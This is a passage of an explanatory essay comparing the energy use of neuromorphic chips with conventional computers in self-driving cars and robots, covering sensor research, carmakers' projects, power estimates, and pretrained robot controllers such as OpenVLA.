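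*How can self-driving cars see better?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports on a photomemristor, a Penn State sensor about the size of a grain of sand that copies how the eye adapts to light. In tests, it adjusted between bright and dark surroundings faster than existing devices. Its developers suggest using it in self-driving cars, which can struggle when a bright light suddenly appears. Their proposal is based on a single component that is still far from being a working car camera.

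Carmakers' neuromorphic projects have mostly produced demonstrations and targets. Mercedes-Benz used a chip from BrainChip in its 2022 Vision EQXX concept car to detect the words "Hey Mercedes", and said it was five to ten times more efficient than conventional voice control. BMW and SynSense announced a project on chips for car interiors the same year. In 2024 Mercedes-Benz began research with the University of Waterloo and said that neuromorphic computing could cut the energy used to process automated-driving data by 90 percent. That figure is an aim for future systems, and the voice-control figure is for a much simpler task than driving.

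Suppose the 90 percent saving came true. Its value would depend on the computer it replaced. Tesla put its 2019 driving computer at 72 watts. Soumya Sudhakar, Vivienne Sze and Sertac Karaman (2023), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, modelled fully autonomous cars with computers that draw 840 watts. An electric car might use 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres at a steady 50 kilometres an hour, which is 7.5 kilowatts, and about 18 kilowatts at 100 kilometres an hour:

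| Driving computer | Saving at 90% | Share of the car's power at 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 W | 65 W | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 840 W | 756 W | 9% | 4% |

For a privately owned car with a modest computer, better tyres would probably save more energy than a more efficient computer. The saving would be largest for a robotaxi with a large computer in slow traffic. At an average of 20 kilometres an hour and the same 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, driving takes three kilowatts, and the saving would be about 20 percent of the total. To achieve this, a chip designer would have to reduce the power of the whole computer. Tesla said in 2019 that the neural networks used only 15 of its computer's 72 watts.

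### Conventional chips and pretrained robots

Conventional deep networks can also run on very little power when engineers design them for it. In *A 64 mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones*, Daniele Palossi and colleagues (2019) put a vision network on a drone that weighs about 30 grams, too small to carry a Jetson. The network processed six images a second on 64 milliwatts, less than a tenth of the idle power of the Loihi test board. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but neuromorphic chips have to outperform designs like this one as well as general-purpose computers.

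Conventional networks have learned quickly on physical robots, which none of the neuromorphic systems above did. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues gave a four-legged robot a world model of the kind that works well on Atari games. The robot started on its back and trained without a simulator. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, then learned to withstand pushes in another ten minutes. Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine reported in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) that a similar robot learned to walk in 20 minutes with a carefully tuned model-free method.

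Pretrained controllers further reduce the practice needed for a new task. Moo Jin Kim, Karl Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained *OpenVLA*, a network with seven billion weights, on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. It turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The team adjusted it for a new robot or task with 10 to 150 more demonstrations. In 2025 Google DeepMind said its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, which runs on the robot itself, could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations. Hugging Face's SmolVLA, also from 2025, has only 450 million weights and learned from fewer than 30,000 recorded episodes.

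This efficiency depends on a lot of pretraining, but many robots can share the same pretraining, as with language models. OpenVLA's pretraining took about 21,500 processor-hours on chips rated at 400 watts, or 8.6 megawatt-hours, roughly what two and a half human brains use in 20 years.

Pretrained controllers need a lot of power to run. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a graphics card rated at 450 watts, so each action may take up to 75 joules, more than half of what a CL1 uses for a move on the grid. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released in 2025, has enough memory for such a model and draws between 40 and 130 watts. That power draw would be a heavy load for a small robot's battery and far too much for a small drone.

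A controller of this size is also where a neuromorphic chip could save the most, but it would not fit on one. Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with room for 128 billion connections in total, or about 111 million per chip, and draws at most 2,600 watts. If each of OpenVLA's weights needed one connection, the model would fill

7 billion / 111 million ≈ 63 chips

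At Hala Point's maximum power per chip, the chips would draw about 140 watts, slightly more than a Jetson Thor. Sparse activity could make that much lower, but only if engineers can get the neurons in this kind of model to fire rarely without making it perform worse.
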